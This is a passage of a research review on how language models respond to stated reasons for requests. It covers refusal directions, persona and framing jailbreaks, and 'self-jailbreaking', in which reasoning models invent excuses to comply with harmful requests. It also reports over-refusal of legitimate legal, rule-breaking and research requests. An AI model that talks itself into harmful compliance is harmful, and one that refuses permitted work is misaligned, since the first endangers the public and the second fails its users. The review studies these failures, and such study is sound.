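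Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each, they compared the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens the chat software adds after the user's message to mark the start of the assistant's turn. This gave one candidate direction per layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of examples.

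The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers removed the part of every hidden state that lay along the chosen direction, the models refused far fewer of them and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

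In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several directions that affect refusal independently, rather than a single one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of underspecified requests, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

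It is also unclear what the direction measures. The models refused most of the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues used, so the direction could reflect a request's harmfulness, the model's tendency to refuse it, or both. Researchers still use the name "refusal direction" for directions found in different ways. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares harmful instructions with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests a model refused with requests it did not. Researchers need to separate harmfulness from refusal to find out what a false reason changes.

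### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where chat models mistakenly accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. They recorded hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat software's closing markers.

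At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful requests that it went on to accept were closer to those of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they were closer to those of harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So the representation at the first position mostly reflected how harmful the request was, and the one at the second mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that the two resulting directions were nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

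Steering along either direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers needed another test to show that the two directions have different meanings. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally said "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. For a request to make a bomb, the model normally said "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No".

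Adding the refusal direction to the bomb question also produced "No". The direction more likely promotes refusal words whatever the question than makes a bomb seem safe. A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction's name describes its function, and that it may work by eliciting refusal words directly. That possibility weakens the claim that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse, but not the evidence for a separate harmfulness signal.

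The same post reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This may help explain why permission to comply on one topic spreads so easily to others, as it did when Kabir and Tiganj rewarded compliance with a single category of harm. Fine-tuning on one topic may weaken a refusal signal that all topics share. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a possible cause but did not test it. They did find that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal.

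### Which signal a jailbreak changes

For jailbreak prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some. They built a classifier on Qwen2's harmfulness signal and tested it on harmful requests worded to persuade. It classified 75% of them correctly, so most still registered as harmful inside Qwen2, but a quarter did not. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, classified 17.8% correctly.

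Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed breakdown in *HARC*. They measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak, at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
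| Giving the model a persona | High | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A fabricated justification could resemble either of the first two kinds, depending on whether it surrounds the request or changes its wording. When the request was reworded, the refusal signal was active but the model complied anyway, which a simple account of refusal doesn't easily explain. Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned once the model was writing a harmful answer, even where the prompt had suppressed it. They argue that by then it was too late for the model to change course.

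They then trained the models to make the two signals rise together on harmful requests, both in the prompt and in the answer. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, and over-refusal did not increase. This supports the view that a gap between the signals contributes to jailbreaks. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusal, so we can't credit all of the improvement to closing the gap.

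In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used the prompts closest to stated reasons. They placed harmful requests in four frames: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and historical case analysis. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, but only between 0% and 10.4% of the framed ones, averaged across the four frames.

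The researchers wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful request, on the same topic and in the same form, and put both in the same frame. They could then measure how much of the difference between harmful and harmless survived:

retention = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

Here r is the average difference between harmful and harmless hidden states for plain requests, and δ is the same difference inside the frame. A value near 1 means the frame preserved the difference along r, and a value near 0 means the frame removed it.

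Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that a model's distinction between harmful and harmless survives at the words of a framed request but weakens before the answer starts. They measured how much of this distinction was retained in the later layers of three models. For requests that the models refused when plain but not when framed, retention was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens where the assistant's turn begins. When the models still refused the framed request, retention at those tokens was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

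This suggests that false reasons mainly interfere with refusal, but the measurement can't rule out that they also make the model represent requests as less harmful. If a frame moves the harmful and harmless requests by the same amount in the harmless direction, δ does not change and retention stays at 1. The result therefore shows that the model can still tell the two requests apart, but not that it represents the harmful request as equally harmful with and without the frame.

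Besides giving a reason, the frames gave the model a role and rules for its response, and these parts reinforced one another. Without the role, adding the scenario to the response rules raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the rules to the scenario raised it by 53.7. A user who only adds "I am a security researcher" might get a smaller effect. Most of the comparisons between plain and framed requests were also flawed because the framed version lacked the standard system message, but Gemma had no system message in either version and showed the same pattern.

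With the best settings, editing the hidden states at the start of the assistant's turn restored refusal for every request tested, so those states do influence the answer. But a related edit also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a similar problem with a different kind of jailbreak in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding a harm direction brought refusals of harmful requests back to 71–83% at best, while the model also refused 40–50% of harmless ones. Reading the same signal without changing it detected every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms. Steering can therefore show that a signal matters, but it is an imprecise safeguard. Steering for purposes unrelated to safety can also undermine it. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model to produce JSON, a data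 format, moved its internal representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones.

### Reasons that nobody gave

Some models invent a justification for a harmful request and then accept it. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although the request had not mentioned this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in models whose extra training had covered only harmless subjects such as mathematics, science and code.

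Researchers tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The ordinary chat models they were built from had attack success rates below 5%. After reasoning training, the rates were between 60% and 95%. In 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, the model supplied at least one excuse of its own in its chain of thought.

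OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or higher counted as a success. A 2 covers answers that are mostly unhelpful but include one useful detail, so the headline rate includes some weak answers. GPT-5 also identified the excuses. In a set of 250 chains of thought that the researchers labelled by hand, it found 93.0% of those that contained an excuse, and 93.9% of those it flagged did contain one. The excuses are therefore probably real, but in most of the models they accompanied fewer than half of the harmful answers, so something else must account for the rest.

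The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same prompts as safe or unsafe, they labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the chain of thought also stated that the request was harmful or illegal. The models had not copied the excuses from their extra training either. One model family, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the common excuse phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in that data. The models could still have learned such excuses from pretraining text, in which people often explain why they are asking.

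In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently found the same behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models. They gave the models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and adversarial requests. The chain of thought had identified the risk before nearly 80% of Qwen3-32B's unsafe answers and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's.

In these cases, the model most often (57–59%) proceeded as if adding a warning made the answer acceptable. In another 37–41%, it reinterpreted the request as benign, for instance as educational. Some WildJailbreak prompts include a cover story, so a model that reinterprets one as benign may be repeating the user's reason rather than inventing one.

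### What an excuse does inside the model

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses had any effect on s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They first extracted two directions from the original Qwen model, using 100 questions that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. For the compliance direction, they compared the model's answers when it was told to help with everything and when it was told to refuse everything. For the perceived harmfulness direction, they compared its answers when it was told to classify every request as unsafe and when it was told to classify every request as safe. Because this second comparison depends on what the model was told to say, the perceived harmfulness direction may partly capture a tendency to use the word "unsafe".

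They then projected the hidden state at the end of each sentence in the chain of thought onto both directions:

score at layer l = ⟨h_l, v_l⟩ / ‖V‖

Here h_l is the hidden state at layer l, v_l is the direction at that layer, and V joins the directions from all layers into one list, so that scores from different layers are comparable. The change in score across a sentence, averaged over layers, measures how much that sentence moved each signal.

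One harmful request was for a website promoting white supremacy. The model first broke down the task and noted that promoting hate is illegal in many places. In the next sentence, it suggested a mock website for educational purposes. A few sentences later, it supposed that the user might be curious or writing a story, then that they might be a student of extremist ideologies. As these excuses accumulated, perceived harmfulness fell and compliance rose. The model warned that such a site would be illegal, then gave instructions for a "mock" version.

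The signal could fall simply because of how a chain of thought develops, so Yong and Bach ran a controlled comparison on 102 hand-labelled cases. Whenever the model wrote a sentence containing an excuse, they kept everything before it and regenerated the sentence until it contained no excuse.

| Sentence in the chain of thought | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
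| Any excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated sentence with no excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Excuse: the user means well | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Excuse: the case is hypothetical | +4.4 | −3.5 |
| Excuse: helping could do some good | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Excuse: the purpose is educational | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Excuse: it is for fiction | +2.9 | −3.0 |
| Excuse: the law may allow an exception | +2.6 | −1.9 |

All six kinds of excuse shifted both signals towards helping. Assuming good intent lowered perceived harmfulness the most, and speculating about the law lowered it the least.

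The changes in perceived harmfulness are more trustworthy than the absolute scores, which depended on how the researchers calculated the harmfulness direction. Before the model began to reason, the StrongREJECT prompts scored as safe when the direction was calculated from the tokens of answers, as in the main analysis, but as strongly unsafe when it was calculated from the tokens of prompts. Perceived harmfulness fell at the excuses with both versions.

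Yong and Bach then tested whether the fall in perceived harmfulness affected the answer. They steered the model towards perceived harmfulness immediately after an excuse. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning a usable outline of how to carry out the request. The model refused more often as the researchers increased the steering strength. When they steered it in the white supremacy example, the model then reasoned that the user might be planning something illegal, and it refused.

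This is good evidence that the signal affects what the model does. But these cases were all harmful requests, so the test could not show whether the same steering would also make the model refuse harmless ones. It may well, since Chowdhury and colleagues' edits caused over-refusal.

### The repair and its limits

Yong and Bach repaired the model by adding as few as 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science and reasoning examples used for s1.1-7B, then training again from the original Qwen. STAR-1 contains 1,000 harmful requests, each with reasoning that applies written usage policies to it, an approach related to the deliberative alignment covered later. The new model refused over 95% of requests on the safety benchmarks, and its performance on maths and science questions did not fall. On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate dropped from 80.2% to 4.9%. The same method lowered a Llama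 model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

The repair was less effective against adversarial prompts. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7% for the Qwen-based model and from 94.1% to 24.6% for the Llama model. Training on all 1,000 examples gave a similar result, so examples of disguised requests would probably help more than additional plain ones.

After the training, about 37% of the repaired model's safe answers still contained an excuse in the chain of thought. In one case, the model considered whether someone requesting a computer virus might be curious or in an educational setting, then refused. The model's compliance score had fallen, which Yong and Bach think is why the excuses no longer led it to comply. Refusing the virus request was right, but a generally less compliant model might also give less weight to a real nurse's reason. The evaluation covered harmful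 requests and reasoning ability, so it cannot show whether this happens.

Mao and colleagues tried to correct the model's excuses by training it on corrected reasoning. The model produced this reasoning by either rewriting the part where it had justified complying or adding a check at the end. For Qwen3-32B, the better method reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 3.2%, while average accuracy on maths, science and coding tests fell from 85.8% to 84.9%. They used 15,000 harmful requests, far more than Yong and Bach, and tested different models.

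It is unclear how common self-jailbreaking is in current commercial systems. Yong and Bach tested open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters and fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens, which gave the models little room to reconsider. Most of their analysis of model internals covers one 7-billion-parameter model. Commercial developers also use safety training that many of these open models lacked, and 50 examples of such training were enough to make a large difference. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a related pattern in 2026 work by Qin and colleagues, where models in role-play complied with harmful requests even though they acknowledged the risk in their reasoning.

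### From invented reasons to users' reasons

If a model can lower its own harm signal with an excuse it has just made up, a user who supplies the same excuse might lower it too. Yong and Bach tested part of this by adding excuses that s1.1-7B had written to the harmful prompts. The excuses got past the safety training of the original Qwen model, which lacked the extra reasoning training, and of models from other families. But the test measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the harm signal fell.

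User-supplied frames seem to affect the model differently from excuses in its chain of thought. Personas and professional scenarios weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal at the request largely intact, whereas an excuse in the chain of thought also lowered perceived harmfulness. Part of the difference may come from where the researchers measured. In these models, a hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so a reason that comes after the request cannot change the states at the request, only later ones. Yong and Bach measured just after the excuse, and they built their directions differently. A fair comparison would need to use the same direction for both kinds of reason and measure at a point after both the request and the reason.

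A model may also treat its own reasoning differently from a user's claim. Its training includes many chains of thought in which later steps build on earlier ones, and many conversations in which users lie. It might therefore discount "I am a nurse" from a user more than "the user is probably a nurse" in its own reasoning. If so, the results for invented excuses would overstate the effect of users' reasons. They could also understate it, since a user's claim is at least some evidence, unlike an invented excuse.

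The biggest gap concerns dual-use requests. StrongREJECT consists of requests that a model should refuse whatever the reason, so any fall in perceived harmfulness is a mistake. For the question about toxic doses, perceived harmfulness should fall somewhat, and researchers would need to know whether a fitting reason lowers it more than a poor one. Even if it did, a nurse and a liar who sent the same words in the same context would produce the same hidden states, so a monitor based on those states could not distinguish them.

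## How well models tell good reasons from bad ones

No model can tell a nurse from someone pretending to be one if both send the same words in the same context. Researchers therefore test only whether a model helps when the stated reason, if true, would justify helping, and declines when the reason would not justify it even if true. They usually keep the request the same and change the context around it.

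### How researchers build the tests

Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, an early test of this general kind, in 2024. It contains 250 safe questions that include alarming words, along with unsafe questions of the same form. For example, a model should answer a question about where to shoot a good photo but refuse one about how to shoot a person. Even small models from 2024 rarely fail it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe questions and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models scored nearly perfectly on the older over-refusal tests. But XSTest changes the request itself instead of adding a reason that would justify it, so a good score shows only that a model understands the question.

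*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries from an earlier benchmark with two contexts, one meant to make an answer safe and one meant to make it unsafe. The contexts follow Contextual Integrity, a theory of privacy on which whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. About 21 people judged each of the 900 query-context pairs, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. Context had a large and statistically significant effect on what people considered safe.

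Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists how often seven models agreed with the majority human judgment on safety, from 77.8% for GPT-4o to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If people had judged the two contexts of every query differently, a model that ignored context would have agreed on half of the items. So models from 2024 already made considerable use of context. The commercial models tended to disagree with people in the safe contexts, which suggests too much caution. However, the scores measure how models judge safety, which may differ from how they respond to requests.

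A single accuracy figure also hides the direction of the errors. Let H be the share of requests with a good reason that the model helps with, so that over-refusal is 1 − H, and let F be the same share for requests with a bad reason. To see whether a model is discerning or merely generous, psychologists who study perception would combine the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that helps with 84% of the well-founded requests and 16% of the other requests has a d′ of about 2. A model that helps with 84% of both kinds has a d′ of 0, as does one that helps with 16% of both. Becoming more permissive raises both H and F and can leave d′ unchanged.

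In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two models acting as judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance in borderline answers (0.356). The paper's measurements of harmful compliance are therefore much less certain than its measurements of over-refusal.

### Small changes of wording

The two contexts in CASE-Bench cover clear cases. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) added the ambiguous ones in between. They used GPT-5.4 to write 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of one task, such as removing sensitive information from a document. Four people checked the labels and accepted nearly all of them. Automatic graders scored every answer for both harm and helpfulness, and an unsafe answer counted as having no usefulness.

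On this scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored highest of 20 models, at 0.56, and the average was 0.42. Malicious requests lower the scores because a safe answer to them can rarely be very useful, but the average for dual-use requests alone was still only 0.48. Unsafe answers accounted for most of the lost usefulness. When models answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a request safely, their answer to the dual-use version was almost as useful.

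Uppaal and colleagues also tested five wordings of each dual-use prompt that all had the same meaning. On average, the models answered all five safely in 53% of sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In 25%, the safety of the answer depended on the wording. If the answers had been based on the user's likely purpose, their safety should not have varied within a set, since the purpose was equally unclear in every wording.

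Some of these reversals may be chance, because most of the models ran at settings that can produce different answers to the same prompt. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* measured this variation by sending refused prompts again, word for word. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 of about 7,000 benign and controversial prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. That share is small, but responses to dual-use prompts written to be borderline would probably vary more. The automatic graders also add some noise. On a scale of 0 to 3, their harm scores for dual-use answers differed from people's by an average of 0.78, while people's scores differed from one another's by 0.56.

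When a model gave an unsafe answer, Uppaal and colleagues showed it the prompt again and asked whether the right response was a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models mostly chose the full answer, so they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, though they had given neither the first time.

### A role implied by the message

A medical study closely matches the nurse example. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described each of 19 psychiatric cases in three ways: as a clinician writing about a patient, as a caregiver writing about a relative, and as a person writing about themselves. They asked 41 models five questions about each case and collected 35,055 answers.

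The models adjusted their answers to the user's apparent role. They advised consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to everyone else, and all 41 models showed this pattern. They also gave doses mainly to clinicians. For binge-eating disorder, they mentioned a dose of lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, in 70 of 240 recommendations to clinicians and 4 of 265 to patients and caregivers.

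The models usually named the drug to patients who asked about medication, but rarely volunteered it. When the question was specifically about medication, they recommended the drug to 91% of clinicians and 79% of patients. When the question was simply what they would recommend, they suggested it to 92% of clinicians and 18% of patients.

The clinicians never said they were clinicians, but they wrote in the clipped style of a medical chart, named the diagnosis and referred to "this patient", while the patients made spelling mistakes and left out apostrophes. The models could have responded to any of these differences, and a liar could copy the style of a chart as easily as claim a job title. Flathers and colleagues set no right answers because experts disagree about treatment, so their study shows that models change their advice with the user's apparent role, but not whether the change is an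 improvement.

### Credentials that backfire

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* that claiming a professional credential can make a model less helpful. They tested four open-weight models small enough for a court to run on its own computers: Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. They used 1,000 harmless questions about subjects such as violence and crime that look toxic at first glance. Each model received every question in four versions: alone, after a claim that the user was a defence lawyer, after a claim that the user worked for a national supreme court, and after a standard jailbreak stating that content restrictions did not apply.

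Both legal claims made Llama, Gemma and Apertus refuse 2 to 20 times as often. Claiming to work for a supreme court had the larger effect on average. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite legal introduction than after the open attempt to switch off their safeguards. Qwen refused only 21 of the 1,000 questions when they had no introduction, and the legal claims barely changed that number.

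The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The table gives refusal rates for requests without and with the claim to work for a supreme court.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
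| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

The claim's effect varied by language, which is good evidence that these models were not weighing the credential. Translation doesn't change the reason, but the claim made Llama refuse 50 percentage points more often in English and 3 points more often in German. On the toxic-looking questions about violence, Apertus's refusal rate rose from 2% to 32% in French and from 1% to 2% in German.

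The effect does not seem to result from crude counting of refusals. The June version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), searched answers for refusal phrases and used only 30 real documents. For the October version, Kucherenko and colleagues added a language model as a second judge, and the French and German results on the toxic-looking questions hardly changed. A more serious gap is that they did not test an irrelevant role. If "I am a pastry chef" raised refusals as much, the models would be reacting to any personal introduction rather than to legal authority.

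All the questions were also harmless, and the models answered most of them even without a credential, so adding one could make little difference. The persuasion trial in the next section used requests that the model was supposed to refuse, and an appeal to authority raised compliance.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes the same backfiring in cybersecurity, where models refused defensive work more often when told that the user had authorisation. It suggests two explanations. A justification may draw attention to how sensitive a request is, or models may have learned from jailbreaks that people who claim authorisation are usually attackers. Neither has direct experimental support. The legal study fits the second explanation only loosely, because Gemma and Apertus objected less to an actual jailbreak than to a lawyer.

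Models can also make the opposite error. *BioDisclose* (2026) turned 24 expert-written biomedical scenarios into 480 prompts with four kinds of context. Academic framing led to the most technical detail on average. Across the five systems, the share of answers that were detailed or worse ranged from 9.2% to 64.0%, but complete procedures stayed below 6% for every system. A later section covers how AI agents respond to false claims of authorisation in practice.

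### Reasons that a rule should not apply

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied reasons based on the rule rather than on the user's role. They asked whether models would help someone get round a rule that does not deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 requests for the study, each from a user who wanted to break a rule. In some, the body imposing the rule had no right to do so. In others, the rule was unjust or absurd, or someone was applying it unfairly. Others were exceptions in the ordinary sense, where the rule was sound but the user had a compelling reason to break it. In the control cases, the rule was fair and the user had no good reason to break it. Automatic checks removed requests that gave a model a separate reason to refuse, such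 as forgery, and kept only those where a moderate observer would see the injustice at once.

Across 18 configurations from seven model families, the models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases where the rule had failed. This includes answers that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer without helping the user do what they had asked. The models helped with 24.6% of these requests but only 4.2% of the controls, so they did distinguish between the two to some extent. They helped least often when a sound rule had a justified exception (22.7%) and most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%).

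Caution about dangerous knowledge explains part of this. An automatic check flagged 57.4% of the requests as needing information that could do harm in other ways, but the models still declined 59.6% of the rest.

In 57.5% of the answers, the model discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but it usually still did not help. Models helped only slightly more often when they discussed this than when they did not (about 26% versus 23%, as implied by the published rates). The true gap may be wider, because human reviewers found that the automatic judge credited models with this discussion too readily, which put some answers in the wrong group.

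Some models were more willing to break rules than others. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests where the rule had failed, far more than any other model, but also with 33.5% of the controls. Its d′ works out at about 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the pooled results of all 18 configurations, so it was also worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models were among the least willing, helping with between 7.7% and 10.8%. Letting the main model reason before answering made almost no difference (9.7% with reasoning and 9.9% without).

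Pattison and colleagues call these refusals a moral error, which is too strong for some of them because the model has only the user's side of the story. A tenant who says the landlord changed a rule retroactively may be leaving something out, and the checks ensured only that the rule was unjust if the story was true. Suggesting a tenants' advice service may therefore be a sensible response. But doubt is a weak reason to refuse when little would go wrong if the story were false, as with many of the requests the models declined. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should consider everyone who might send such a message, which favours helping for a petty rule with few consequences.

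### Judging an act and helping with it

Research misconduct is one area where a model's statements about an act can be compared with its behavior. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) used a benchmark of 270 research scenarios, each in five versions. Four versions are requests for help with misconduct, ranging from open to very covert, and the fifth is a legitimate request. In a covert version, the user might ask for a more concise methods section that leaves out the use of synthetic images.

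When asked whether helping would involve misconduct, eight models answered yes for 91% of the most covert requests. The models refused only about a third of the same requests when given them separately as ordinary tasks.

The researchers then looked for features of the requests that changed the refusal rate. Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote requests one feature at a time, and a second model checked that nothing else important had changed. Turning an instruction to do something into a question about whether doing it was acceptable had the largest effect, raising refusal from 52% to 88% for the 32 rewrites that passed the checks.

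This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the rewrite changes the task. If a researcher asks whether she may leave out the synthetic images, the model can answer no, and that presumably counts as a refusal. The same model might still have agreed to write the section. Two smaller effects are more informative because the task stayed the same. The refusal rate rose from 49% to 65% when the prompt included the facts that the text would conceal, and from 55% to 63% when it included what the user stood to gain. In both cases, the models responded to additional evidence of wrongdoing.

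When asked to judge requests, the models labelled 92% of the misconduct requests as misconduct, but also about a quarter of the legitimate ones. When asked to help, they refused 58% of the misconduct requests and only 2% of the legitimate ones. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for judging and 2.3 for acting, so the models separated the two kinds of request about equally well in both tasks. The gap between 92% and 58% reflects a lower threshold for calling a request misconduct than for refusing it.

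System prompts made the models refuse more often and improved their ability to tell misconduct from legitimate requests. Telling the models to assess each request before responding raised refusal of misconduct from 58% to 87%, while false refusals rose from 2% to 6%. Reminding them of ten principles of responsible research raised refusal of misconduct to 86% and false refusals to 4%. The corresponding d′ values are about 2.7 and 2.8. These figures are rough because they pool eight very different models. With the first instruction, refusal of the most covert requests rose from 8.5% to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 5.6% to 31.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

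### Following a stated priority

A model that weighs reasons should also be able to weigh them differently when told which matters most. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CORDA* with 90 moral dilemmas and ten models of up to 26 billion parameters. They recorded each model's choice without guidance, then gave it a ranked list of priorities, such as minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots.

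In four of the dilemmas, the models were told to minimise total harm and could sacrifice one person to save five. All ten models pulled a lever to divert a trolley in more than 90% of runs, but nine of them did nothing in more than half of the runs when they had to push someone off a footbridge. Compliance collapsed when the models had to throw someone out of a lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for organs.

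Singh and colleagues call a model value-coincident if its habits happen to match the stated priority, and value-aware if it follows the priority even when its habits conflict with it. They conclude that these models were largely value-coincident and had learned to avoid the kind of output that safety training penalises. Depending on the model, 14.0% to 27.4% of choices were wrong both with and without the instructions.

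Another possible explanation is that the models learned this distinction from human writing before any safety training, since people also accept pulling the lever more readily than pushing someone off the footbridge. Some of the errors did not come from avoiding harm. In a burning building, Command-R 7B chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, although its instructions ranked preventing human harm first. It argued that the robots could rescue people later, which is a bad argument that appeals to the priority in its instructions. Reasoning models invent similar excuses for complying with harmful requests.

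It is also unclear whether a model should always follow the instructions. A user who gives the model a priority under which killing is right is giving it a justification for harm, and Singh and colleagues say their results do not support letting users override safety behaviour at will. Resisting such instructions protects against fabricated justifications, but it is a fault when the priority is legitimate, such as a hospital's triage rules, and the model cannot apply it.

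### Telling reasons from cues

Models respond to reasons. Otherwise, they would have scored far lower on CASE-Bench and treated Pattison and colleagues' control cases like the rest. But they also respond to features unrelated to the reason, such as the language of the message, and the effect can be just as large. Their explanations do not establish which of the two caused a particular response. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of 16 models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, but a model can give a moral explanation for a refusal triggered by a single alarming word.

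Models rely on cues partly because of how developers write training examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples mixed with ordinary instructions and varied only the form of the refusals. When the refusals began with a stock apology followed by an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions. It answered 71% when the refusals left out the apology, and 80% when the explanation also named what was harmful about the request. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from 2% to between 4% and 5%. An apology that fits every refusal teaches a model little about why it should refuse, so the model learns to associate the apology with alarming words.

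To separate the two in the case of stated reasons, researchers could cross roles with requests. Suppose that a nurse and a locksmith each ask about toxic doses and about opening a lock without a key. Writing P for the probability of help, the quantity of interest is:

fit = [P(nurse, dose) − P(locksmith, dose)] − [P(nurse, lock) − P(locksmith, lock)]

If a model treats all professionals equally, both brackets are zero. If it favors nurses over locksmiths by the same amount on every subject, the brackets cancel. Fit is positive only if the model matches the role to the request. For example, if the probabilities for the nurse and the locksmith are 90% and 40% on the dose request, and 30% and 80% on the lock request, fit is 100 percentage points.

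A model could still pass by associating the word "nurse" with the word "dose". A harder test would keep these words but change what they imply. A nurse asking about a patient in her care has a good reason to know the toxic dose, while a nurse asking about a patient who has just left money to her in a will gives cause for concern. The answers should differ between these two messages but stay the same when either is translated or rephrased. Researchers would also need to repeat each prompt word for word to measure chance variation, and include an irrelevant role such as a pastry chef. They could then raise the stakes from a painkiller to a nerve agent. A model that weighs reasons should give the nurse's role less influence as the possible harm grows, until the role makes no difference.

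## Persuasion by authority, commitment and moral appeal

Someone who wants a harmful answer can mention a famous chemist, praise the model, ask a milder question first, or insist that a good cause is at stake, without inventing a story that would justify the answer. People often give in to such appeals, and language models learned from what people wrote, so researchers who study persuasion test whether models also give in to considerations that should carry little or no weight.

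### Forty techniques and up to 400 attempts

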